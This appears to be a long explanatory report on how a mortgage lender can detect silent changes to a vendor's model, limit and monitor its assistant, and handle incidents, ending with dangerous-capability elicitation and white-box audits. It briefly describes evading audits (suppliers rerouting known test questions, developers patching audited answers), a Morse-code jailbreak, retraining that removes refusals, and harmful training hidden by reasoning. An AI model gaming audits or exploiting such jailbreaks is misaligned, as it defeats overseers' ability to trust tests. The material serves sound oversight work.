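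In mid-August 2025, results from an existing benchmark showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from ChatGPT-5 through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the conversations in early October under the same API name, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, which suggests that ChatGPT-5 had changed rather than the test.

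The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The comparison used only 14 opening messages, and an AI model graded both sets of replies. Human graders also read the October conversations and scored helpful behaviour at about 2.6 times harmful behaviour, not ten times.

The API name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias that OpenAI describes as pointing to the snapshot currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had therefore never promised that the model behind it would stay the same, and the study isn't evidence that a dated snapshot changed. It does show that a model reached through an alias can change after a deployer has tested it. The model improved in this case, but an August test report would have been just as wrong by October if the model had got worse.

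Kirgis and colleagues also found large differences in how models behaved through the API and on the ChatGPT website, even though OpenAI presents the models as identical or nearly so. GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.4 on the website. The lender's staff therefore can't check its assistant by typing a few questions into a vendor's public chatbot.

### Honest updates and undisclosed substitution

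Most changes are probably ordinary maintenance, such as fixing a fault, tightening a filter or moving a model to newer chips, and the vendor may not think them worth announcing. Undisclosed substitution is when a vendor charges for one model but serves another, usually a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues' definition covers a smaller model, one from a different family, and even a compressed copy of the same model.

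Either kind of change can make the lender's test results out of date. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a safety claim is usable only if a later reader can tell which system it was about. A claim may have been true of the configuration tested in March, but it gives a June customer no assurance if nobody can establish whether the June service has the same configuration.

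The choice of test depends on whether the supplier might try to hide changes. If the supplier is honest, the lender can send the same questions every week and compare the answers. A dishonest supplier could recognise those questions and send them to the genuine model, or substitute the cheaper model for only one request in ten. Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a supplier that tunes a new configuration to give the old answers to the questions an auditor is likely to ask, which even unlimited use of the API might not expose.

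The vendor's own labels aren't enough to show whether a model has changed. OpenAI's API can attach a code called a system fingerprint to its replies to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. None of the names, including the dated snapshots, had a fingerprint stable enough to identify what someone had tested. A new fingerprint doesn't prove that the weights changed, because the configuration also includes software and hardware.

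### Tracking log probabilities

Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the reply. A token with a probability of 55% has a log probability of about −0.60, and less likely tokens have lower values. Testers can use these numbers to detect a change in the model that is too small to alter most replies.

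They also vary slightly between identical requests, because a server processes each request alongside other customers' requests and may use different chips each time. A tester therefore has to compare averages. The method of Chauvin and colleagues has five steps:

1. Send a very short prompt, such as the letter "x", repeatedly. Ask for one token of output and the log probabilities of the leading candidates.
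2. Do the same in a later period.
3. Average each candidate token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is *S*.
5. Shuffle the requests between the two periods many times and recalculate *S* each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce an *S* at least as large as the real one.

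Suppose the lender sends "x" four times in March and four times in April, and three candidate tokens come back.

| Candidate token | March average | April average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.60 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| "X" | −1.20 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| "It" | −2.30 | −2.40 | 0.10 |

*S* = (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10) ÷ 3 = 0.20

Suppose also that no single value was more than 0.02 from its monthly average. There are 70 ways to divide eight requests into two groups of four. Swapping even one March request with one from April roughly halves *S*, so only the real division and the same division with the months swapped give a value as high as 0.20. The p-value is 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.03, which means a difference this large would be unlikely if nothing had changed.

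#### How well it works

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark of small changes by making 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models. They trained some copies further, on as little as one example, and deleted weights from others or added random noise to them. Log-probability tracking achieved an AUC of 0.915, where AUC is the chance that a comparison with an altered copy gives a higher *S* than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

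Asking the model 100 algebra questions and comparing its accuracy scored 0.878. The margins of error overlap, so tracking isn't clearly more accurate, but it is far cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one endpoint (one model served by one supplier) would cost about $0.14 a year with tracking and $332 with the algebra questions.

The researchers then followed 189 commercial endpoints for over four months. An hourly test that raised an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 0.05 would produce more than 400 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. They therefore reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The *S* of 0.20 in the example would not have met this threshold.

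The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but the suppliers have not confirmed them. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable because anyone can keep a copy. The researchers had asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

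No changes were detected on 19 endpoints served by OpenAI itself, but one was detected on GPT-4o served by Microsoft's Azure. The OpenAI result is consistent with the unstable fingerprints, because OpenAI could move a model to different servers, and so change its fingerprint, without measurably affecting its output.

#### What it misses

The main limit on these checks is the access that suppliers allow. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the vendors that did not offer them in March 2025. Suppliers can also reduce access. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes single-token checks impossible there. OpenAI did not apply this minimum to its own API.

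The test also covers only the first token of the reply to a harmless prompt. If the vendor made its filters stricter about conversations on debt, the reply to "x" would probably stay the same while customers in difficulty got more refusals. Comparing each day's values with the previous day's can miss a series of small changes, so the lender should also compare them with values from the week of its last full test.

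### Tests that need only text

Asking a model what it is is not a reliable way to check whether it has changed. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer, but not their size or whether someone had compressed them. Models also usually claimed a different identity when given a hidden instruction to do so. Software trained to distinguish a compressed model's writing from the original's was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

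Chauvin and colleagues found a more sensitive method that uses text alone. They look for "border inputs", short prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. When the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a border input sometimes produces one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model can break the tie. The tester finds a few border inputs, samples each 50 times as a baseline, and later sends each three times to see whether the mix of first tokens has changed.

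This method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. In a trial on 53 commercial endpoints, it found lasting changes on eight within 23 days, including Together AI's announced redirection. It suits closed models because it compares a service with its own past behaviour, which doesn't require the weights. But the researchers found border inputs on only 78% of the 131 endpoints they surveyed, and they left out expensive endpoints, so it is less certain how well the method works on the leading closed models.

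Other tests compare a service with a genuine copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes one reply from the API for each prompt and 100 from a copy on the tester's own machine. The test scores every reply by how unlikely its words are under the genuine model, then ranks the API's reply among the 100. If the models are identical, the API's replies are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so a cluster of high or low ranks suggests that the API is using a different model.

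The test is designed to have a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its power, the chance that it detects a real substitution, depends on the share of replies that come from the substitute. Averaged over all shares from 0% to 100%, power was 0.39 to 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits and at least 0.86 for models with a hidden prompt that disabled their safety training. For two of the three models compressed to 8 bits, power was about 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate, so the test could not detect the compression.

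Zhu and colleagues assumed that the tester knew the supplier's settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) dropped that assumption. Honest suppliers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, all of which affect the text. API-TAIL first adjusts for a shift across the whole batch of replies. It then counts the individual replies that still look unlikely to have come from the claimed model, and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would explain.

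On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. At the endpoint with the highest rate, a customer who ran the audit monthly would still have a 58% chance of wrongly suspecting the supplier at least once a year. When a substitute model answered one in ten of 200 requests, API-TAIL's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 trials. It was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one of those trials it detected nothing. After Mei and colleagues made the rank-based test tolerate the same range of honest settings, it had no power in the same comparison.

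| Method | Compares the service with | Needs | Works on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Its own past | Log probabilities | Only if the API returns them |
| Border inputs | Its own past | Text, and control of temperature | Often |
| Rank-based test | A genuine copy | Text and the model's weights | No |
| API-TAIL | A genuine copy | Text and the model's weights | No |

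The lender can't use the last two methods because only the vendor has the model's weights. The lender can find out whether the service has changed since it ran its own tests, but not whether the model it originally tested was the one advertised. If a cloud host sells the same model, the lender could compare the host's replies with the vendor's, but Cai and colleagues warn that differences in serving software can make two honest services look like different models.

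### Hardware attestation

A supplier could offer much stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that the machine's operator can't secretly read or alter. As the software and weights load, the hardware calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of them changes. It signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The lender could check the signature and compare the hash with the one from the week of its tests, without seeing the weights.

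Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed environment slowed an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests running at once, total output fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. A mortgage customer wouldn't notice an extra 11 milliseconds. The leading closed models run across many chips, so the slowdown could differ for them.

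The main obstacle is that the vendor must co-operate by running the model on suitable hardware, issuing the signed codes and letting someone inspect the software they cover. The lender must also trust the chip's manufacturer. If the vendor's filters and router run outside the sealed environment, the vendor can still change them without affecting the code. A matching code shows only that the model is the same one, so it may still have any faults it had before.

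### Whether a change matters

Log-probability tracking can detect the effect of training a model on a single extra example. Such a change might not affect any of the lender's 2 million conversations, while a new filter that the tracker misses could affect thousands. The lender should therefore repeat its mortgage tests after an alarm, and also on a schedule even without an alarm.

To interpret the repeat test, the lender needs to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends testing the same model twice and comparing the results. If the lender's unchanged assistant gets 18 of 1,000 questions wrong in one run and 23 in the next, a rise from 20 to 24 after an alarm is little evidence that the model has changed. Kaplan also wants anyone who reports "no change" to give the largest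 change the test could have missed.

An overall score can hide a change in one kind of behaviour. In Kaplan's preliminary experiment, a combined score for seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of them clearly shifted. Similarly, the lender's assistant could become better at quoting balances and worse at noticing that a customer can't pay, while its overall score stayed the same.

A model's settings can also hide a change in its behaviour. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The experiment used two small open-weight models and deliberate retraining, so it doesn't show how often vendors' updates have this effect. But a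 deployer that shortens or disables reasoning to save money should treat the reconfigured model as a new version and test it again.

### The lender's routine

The lender starts by putting a fixed snapshot in its code and recording its name with each reply. It then builds a regression set, a collection of tests that it repeats to find out whether anything has got worse. Chishti and colleagues suggest grouping these tests by the harm a failure could cause, with a separate pass mark for each group. The lender might use 2,000 conversations:

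| Group | Conversations | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account figures | 1,000 | No more errors than normal variation explains | Hold the update and investigate |
| Early repayment charges | 300 | No wrong charge | Block the update |
| Customers in financial difficulty | 300 | Every customer who needs staff reaches them | Send these customers straight to staff |
| Prompt injection | 200 | No false phone number on screen | Block the update |
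| Drafted forms | 200 | Every required field present and valid | Switch off form drafting |

At the prices used earlier, one run costs about $120 in model fees, or about $6,200 a year if the lender runs it weekly. The check is a warning system and doesn't replace the larger test behind the lender's published failure rate. Like that test, it needs some fresh questions each time.

Separate pass marks stop an improvement in one group from cancelling out a serious failure in another. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, similarly distinguish failures with a reasonable price, such as a mistaken refund, from severe harms, for which they set fixed limits. The lender could accept slightly clumsier answers in return for a faster model, but it shouldn't accept more leaks of personal data in return for speed.

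Evidence for this kind of routine is still limited. Chishti and colleagues tested their routine on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. Database and login code stayed stable across models, while tasks that required a strict output format often failed. One model's database function passed its tests one day and failed a test the next, and they suspected an unannounced change to the model. With so few runs, randomness could explain the failure equally well. They acknowledge choosing their pass marks by intuition.

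#### Blocking an update and rolling one back

The lender can block a model update only if it chooses when to adopt new versions. Suppose the approved snapshot gets 20 of 1,000 account questions wrong and a new one gets 15 wrong. The new snapshot corrects 17 of the old errors but introduces 12 others. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 12 would happen nearly half the time, so the lower total is weak evidence of improvement. The lender should read the 12 new errors before deciding. If nine of them understate what a customer owes, it should keep the old snapshot.

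The lender should also avoid changing the model and its instructions to the model at the same time, because it won't know which change caused a new error. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, treats this as the riskiest kind of change and advises testing each change separately before testing both together.

If the vendor changes the service under an existing name, the lender may have no old version to return to. It can undo its own recent edits, switch to a second model that has already passed testing, turn off the affected function or send customers to staff. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an AI agent as soon as its model changes, discarding the old baseline and reinstating the agent only after new tests. That is sensible for an agent that makes payments. The lender's assistant can't move money, so it would be more proportionate to suspend only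 its answers about charges for the few hours the regression set takes to run.

### When a retirement date forces a move

The lender can postpone an optional update indefinitely, but it can't keep using a snapshot that the vendor has stopped serving. If the vendor gives six months' notice, the lender should first run the old snapshot on its full regression set and a large sample of other questions, and save every reply. These replies will be the only basis for comparison once nobody outside the vendor can run the snapshot.

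In the first month, the deploying organisation tests the replacement with the existing instructions, so that any differences come from the model alone. It can spend the next two months adapting the instructions. In the fourth month it runs the full test on questions the developers haven't seen, and if the replacement passes, it moves a small share of customers to the new model in the fifth. It keeps the sixth month free for fixing problems.

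The lender also needs a plan in case the replacement fails. A cloud host may serve the old snapshot for a few months after the vendor stops, but the lender would have to test the host's version too. A second vendor's model is a realistic option only if the lender has kept testing it, perhaps every quarter. Otherwise the lender can launch a narrower assistant that quotes balances and opening hours and leaves repayment charges to staff.

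As the date approaches, managers will be tempted to lower the pass marks. If the lender is willing to accept a higher error rate temporarily, the responsible senior manager should approve the new limit and its end date before seeing the replacement's results.

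## Limiting and monitoring the application in use

The lender's own software limits what the assistant can do, and those limits still hold when a new model makes the lender's test results obsolete. The FCA calls work on such limits "harness engineering", a term that covers the environment, controls and processes around a model that make its outputs useful, safe and reliable. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law firm's blog, reported the term from observations on AI and cyber resilience that the regulator published in September. A deployer builds most of the harness itself, so it can inspect those parts even when the model is closed.

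### Why a missing permission is strong evidence

Suppose the lender had given the assistant a payment tool and told it to pay only when the customer asked. If 3,000 test conversations produced no wrongful payments, there could still be up to 2,000 a year in use. If 30,000 produced none, there could still be up to 200. Even 6 million test conversations without one, three times the assistant's yearly traffic, would not rule out one wrongful payment a year.

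The assistant connects to the lender's systems through an account that can only read the logged-in customer's mortgage details, search product documents and save a draft form. The lender gave the assistant no payment tool, so the software cannot carry out a payment request that the model outputs, and the payment system would reject the assistant's account anyway. An engineer can check the account's three permissions in an afternoon, and the result holds whichever model the assistant uses.

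This evidence has weak points too, but they are in systems that the lender can examine. Someone may have widened the account's permissions for a trial and forgotten to narrow them, or a bug in the forms system may submit drafts by itself. The lender therefore keeps the permission list, a record of everyone who has changed it, and the results of the scripted attacks described earlier. It reruns those attacks whenever it changes its own software.

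An assistant that can't make payments can still cause customers to lose money. If it quotes too low a charge for leaving a fixed rate, a borrower may sign with another lender. If it gives a false phone number, a customer may pay a fraudster directly. The assistant may also play down the cost of a longer loan, or reveal personal data that it had permission to read.

### The other limits

| Limit | What holds whatever the model outputs | Harm that remains |
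|---|---|---|
| No payment permission | The assistant can't make a payment | The customer acts on bad information |
| Read-only access to one customer's records | The assistant can't alter records or fetch anyone else's | That customer's own data leaks |
| Caps on tool calls and spending | One conversation can't exceed a known cost | Wrong answers within the cap |
| Fixed rules for replies | Charges come from the lender's calculator | Misleading advice around a correct figure |
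| Staff approval of forms | No form takes effect without a member of staff | Staff approve a bad form |

Read-only access prevents tampering, but data can still leak. The lender reduces that risk by sending the model the customer's balance, interest rate and fixed-rate end date, but not their employer or date of birth. It also removes links to outside websites from replies, because a web address can carry account data to whoever runs the site.

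A cap on tool calls ends loops in which the assistant calls a tool, misreads the result and calls it again. At the prices used earlier, an average conversation costs about six cents. If each repeated call cost the same and took two seconds, one stuck conversation would cost about $5,200 over a weekend, compared with $1.20 under a cap of 20 calls. A daily spending cap for the whole assistant protects the budget, but one abusive user could exhaust it and shut out everyone else, so there should also be a limit for each customer.

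Limiting the share of customers who get a new version gives the lender time to notice faults before they affect many people. The assistant handles about 230 conversations an hour, so a bad version released to all customers would affect more than 900 conversations in four hours. If the lender released it to only 5% of customers, it would affect about 45.

Output checks vary in how much they depend on the model. A rule that inserts the charge from the lender's calculator works with any model. A classifier that detects regulated advice is less dependable. Suppose 10,000 conversations a year include such advice, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the nearly 2 million acceptable conversations. It then misses 1,000 conversations that include advice and sends nearly 40,000 customers to staff unnecessarily. The lender measured the 90% rate on one model's way of writing, so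 it has to measure it again when the model changes.

### Human approval

On 19 November 2026 the PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England published "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. They wrote that human oversight must be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes", according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). The practices are not binding and concern cyber defence rather than mortgage forms, but the lender can apply the same standard to its own staff.

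Suppose the assistant drafts 100,000 forms a year and 2% contain an error that matters. Staff who catch 90% of the errors let 200 bad forms through, while staff who catch half let through 1,000. The lender can estimate the share its staff catch by mixing 100 forms with known errors into the queue and withdrawing them before they take effect. If staff catch 80, their true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Staff need to see the account record and the customer's own words beside each draft, because the assistant's summary may contain the same error as the draft.

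At four minutes a form, this work takes about 6,700 hours a year, or roughly four full-time jobs. Managers will want to reduce that time, and a rushed approval can look the same in the records as a careful one.

The lender also can't assume that two imperfect checks fail independently. A filter that catches 90% of errors and staff who catch 80% would together catch 98% if their misses were unrelated. If both tend to miss the same subtle errors, the combined figure could be barely above 90%.

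Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than human approval, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). That makes sense for systems that act faster than anyone can read. But a named executive won't notice that one form extends a loan by ten years instead of five. The lender needs its senior manager to decide which actions are worth having a person approve, and to answer for the rest. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reported that in November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

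### What the lender can record

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) that deployers should expect security failures as part of normal operation, because testing and filters won't stop them all. Their position paper follows a request through eight stages, from the user's first message to the final reply, and sets out what to monitor for 14 categories of threat. For prompt injection, deployers would record the raw prompt, the source and search rank of each retrieved document, a hash of each passage, the format of each tool's output, and where in the prompt the software inserted outside text.

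All of these records come from software that a deployer can control. If a customer complains in May about a conversation in March, the lender can retrieve the documents the search attached, the results of each tool call, the model's reply and any changes the lender's filters made. It can then check whether the model received the right table of charges. The log should also record the model snapshot and the version of the instructions, and the assistant's account should not have permission to edit the log.

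Storing the conversations costs little, since at about 5,500 tokens each, a year of text would take up roughly 44 gigabytes. Privacy is the greater concern, because the log becomes a large record of people's financial worries. Customers generally have six years to take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and sometimes longer. The lender might keep the figures it quoted, and the documents supporting them, for that long and delete the rest of each conversation sooner.

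The lender can't log what happens beyond the API. It usually doesn't learn which of the vendor's safeguards examined a request, what hidden instructions the vendor added or which server replied. It may also receive little of the model's reasoning text. OpenAI has withheld the full text from API customers since its first reasoning model in 2024, partly because competitors could train on it. It offers summaries instead, but another model writes these and may omit the step that mattered. Even the full text may show no sign that the model is misbehaving.

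### Whether black-box access rules out a proper audit log

These gaps support an argument that proper audit logging is infeasible with only black-box access to the model, but whether it is infeasible depends on what the log is for.

In a rough sorting of the 14 categories in Zhang and colleagues' list, about ten leave most of their evidence in the deployer's own layers. These include prompt injection, runaway tool calls, poisoned documents and leaks of sensitive data. The vendor or host holds much of the evidence for the other four, which are tampering with the model, theft of the model, leaks of memorised training data and removal of the hidden marks that identify a model's output.

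An organisation with only black-box access can sometimes run a check that seems to need the vendor's data. The paper proposes measuring how far a question lies from ordinary ones by comparing it with either the model's training data or past harmless questions. The lender doesn't have the training data, but it has plenty of past questions to use instead.

The argument therefore fails when a log is needed to establish what the application received, did and sent to the customer. The lender can usually handle a complaint about a wrong charge with this kind of log. The argument succeeds when a log is needed to explain why the model produced a particular answer, or to prove which model produced it, as it is when an investigator suspects that the model is deliberately misleading people.

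### Watching the live service

Logs are of little use if nobody reads them, yet only around half of the firms in the regulators' survey reported ongoing monitoring. Reading a random sample is a slow way to find rare faults. If a change makes the assistant fail seriously in 0.5% of conversations, or about 190 a week, staff who read 200 random conversations that week have only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

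The lender therefore runs automatic checks on every conversation and has staff review only what those checks can't judge. It counts refusals, transfers to staff, blocked phone numbers and complaints, and compares each count with its usual range. It also monitors rejected tool requests. A rejected payment request doesn't affect the customer's money, but it may be a sign that someone is attacking the assistant or that the model has changed.

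### When something goes wrong

On a Tuesday, the lender's monitoring shows that the assistant has refused 12% of conversations about missed payments since Saturday, up from 1%. The lender has changed nothing, so a new filter at the vendor is a likely cause.

The manager on duty first sends these customers straight to staff, and needs the authority to do so without waiting for a committee. The team saves the logs and settings before anyone starts a repair, then searches for the people affected. If 3% of conversations concern missed payments, there were about 490 such conversations over the three days, and the assistant refused about 60. Staff can telephone 60 people that afternoon, so those customers shouldn't have to wait until the team finds the cause, which may take weeks.

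The report to the vendor should include the time and request number of several failures, the model name, the refusal rates before and after, and a short example with invented customer details that reproduces the problem. The lender asks what changed and whether other customers have reported the same thing. The report should be sent promptly because the vendor may delete its own record within weeks. Unless the contract requires the vendor to investigate, it may only acknowledge the report.

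The lender's duty to report to regulators doesn't depend on the vendor's answer. If the assistant had shown one customer another's data, the lender would have to tell the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The FCA also expects authorised firms to report anything it would reasonably expect to be told about. The lender can report what it knows and add the cause later.

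According to Financial News, the regulators' November practices also call on boards to seek assurance that controls are well designed and will work during an incident. The lender can partly check the second point by switching off the assistant's form drafting on a quiet morning, without warning the team, and timing how long it takes to restore normal service.

### Working without the model

The lender's fifth claim is that customers can still reach staff in time for any mortgage deadline if the model becomes unavailable. The assistant handles about 5,500 conversations a day. If half of those customers phoned instead and each call took eight minutes, the lender would need about 52 people to answer them. If it had 20, they could take about 1,050 of the 2,750 calls.

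The claim can still hold if the lender can identify urgent customers. If 3% of customers have a deadline within a week, they would make about 165 calls a day, enough work for three or four people. The lender needs a telephone menu or web form that identifies these customers without using the model. Such a claim is more informative than a target like "restore the service within 24 hours". In October 2025 the same three regulators observed that the most mature firms already considered more than duration when setting limits on disruption from a cyber attack, including its value and volume, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reported. The examples came mainly from large, complex firms, but the approach is easy to copy.

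A second supplier helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Two vendors' models may run on the same cloud host or depend on the same login service. In a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury asked firms to be able to identify, monitor and manage the external services built into their networks. Their concern was attackers who use AI, but an inventory of those services would also show the lender which of its fallbacks share a weak point.

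An exit plan covers a permanent break with the vendor, for example after a large price rise or because the vendor ends the contract. The lender should keep its instructions, test questions and logs on its own systems, in formats that another model can use. It should also estimate how long switching would take and compare that with the notice period in its contract.

O'Hanlon reported that the FCA warned about "overreliance" on AI providers in its October examples of good and poor practice. Latham & Watkins, in an analysis carried by LawFuel, predicts closer supervision and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and have evidence ready. For the lender, useful evidence would include the date of its last rehearsal without the model and the number of urgent customers who got through.

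### More tools, weaker limits

Limits are easiest to defend when an assistant has few tools. Each new tool adds its own risks and can be harmful in combination with others. For example, an assistant that can both read account records and send email to any address can leak data, which it could not do with either tool alone. The number of pairs to check grows faster than the number of tools, from three pairs with three tools to 435 with 30.

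A general-purpose tool weakens the evidence further. A web browser logged in as the customer is one entry on the permission list, but it lets the assistant do almost anything the customer can do online. An engineer can no longer tell from the list what the assistant is able to do, so the lender has to fall back on measuring what it usually does.

Regulators have noticed AI applications moving from answering questions to taking actions. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) describes the regulator's main concern as agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The FCA also noted that a product may need no authorisation at launch but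 come within its rules as the product develops. A software firm that adds a payment tool to its budgeting assistant should therefore check its legal position as well as its code.

The lender can let the assistant do more and still make a fairly strong claim about what it cannot do. Suppose the assistant may make mortgage overpayments of up to £500 per customer per day, only from the customer's own bank account to their own mortgage, with a daily limit of £50,000 across all customers. The claim changes from "cannot move money" to "can move at most £50,000 a day, and only into customers' own mortgages". The lender could reverse a mistaken payment, but the customer might miss a rent payment or a bill in the meantime.

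If the lender refuses all such tools, customers wait days for a simple rate switch, and staff spend thousands of hours on forms that are nearly all correct. If the official assistant is too restricted to be useful, employees may paste customers' details into a public chatbot that has none of the lender's controls. The lender could reasonably let the assistant submit requests that a customer can cancel free of charge within 14 days, but still require staff to approve longer loan terms, which can cost a borrower thousands of pounds and are harder to undo.

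## Dangerous capabilities that application tests do not reveal

The lender's controls limit what its assistant can do to a mortgage account, but the model behind the assistant has many abilities unrelated to mortgages, some of which could be dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists knowledge useful for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with skill at psychological manipulation, AI research and acting autonomously. It distinguishes these capabilities from a model's propensity to use them.

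The most important measure of a dangerous capability is uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could easily get elsewhere. A model gives almost no uplift by explaining what a computer virus is. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. The same knowledge often has good uses. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom, so a question about venom could come from a drug company or from someone planning to poison a person.

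The lender's 3,000 test conversations provide no evidence about these dangerous capabilities, because mortgage customers don't ask for help with things like attacking a power grid. The application could pass every quality check for years without anyone finding out whether the underlying model can give that help.

### Why a test gives only a lower limit

Adding hacking questions to the test would not reliably show whether a model can hack. If the model breaks into a practice computer, the tester knows that it can. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have declined the task, misunderstood the instructions, lacked a tool or run out of time. Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do.

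Sometimes rewording a request is enough to expose a dangerous capability that tests missed. The Singapore document mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release. Giving a model tools can have a larger effect, because a model that can run its own code can read the error message and try again. Further training can undo the training that taught a model to decline, exposing an ability it already had.

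Testers can't know what the next improvement in their methods would have revealed. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users might achieve. OpenAI tries to raise that bound by testing versions of its models that almost never refuse. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

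#### How a larger budget changed one estimate

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, to keep tests affordable. Raising that limit is one kind of elicitation. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests with much larger limits in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt cost about $10.

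AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a skilled person would need for the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this time horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

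Even 14 hours is not an upper limit. In the March tests, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so there was no obvious budget at which to stop. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, deliberately used simple methods, such as summarising a model's earlier work so it could continue for longer, so specialists could probably get more out of the same models. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a test with a fixed budget may miss more of what each new generation can do.

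Larger budgets don't help with everything. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. In the cyber tests, the software also signalled when a model had succeeded, which would have helped the model decide whether to keep trying.

The lender's 3,000 test conversations use about 16.5 million tokens in total, a third of what AISI allowed for one attempt at one task. If the lender asked a few hacking questions at its usual conversation length and got poor answers, it would learn very little about what a determined attacker could do with the model.

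Vendors have much better access to their models than deployers do, but they still can't always rule out a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### The argument for looking inside the model

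One response is to give outside testers more access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies has to guess which of a vast number of possible inputs might matter, and so will tend to miss failures with unusual triggers. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without repairing the underlying fault. The auditor cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

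White-box access makes the search for dangerous capabilities more efficient. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, apply the most promising change and repeat, instead of having to try different wordings and watch the replies. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which may expose a fault even if nobody has found the words that trigger it. Another option is to retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

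Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. A black-box auditor can compare many answers and report that no pattern appeared, while a white-box auditor can train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't hold the information it would need to adjust its answers.

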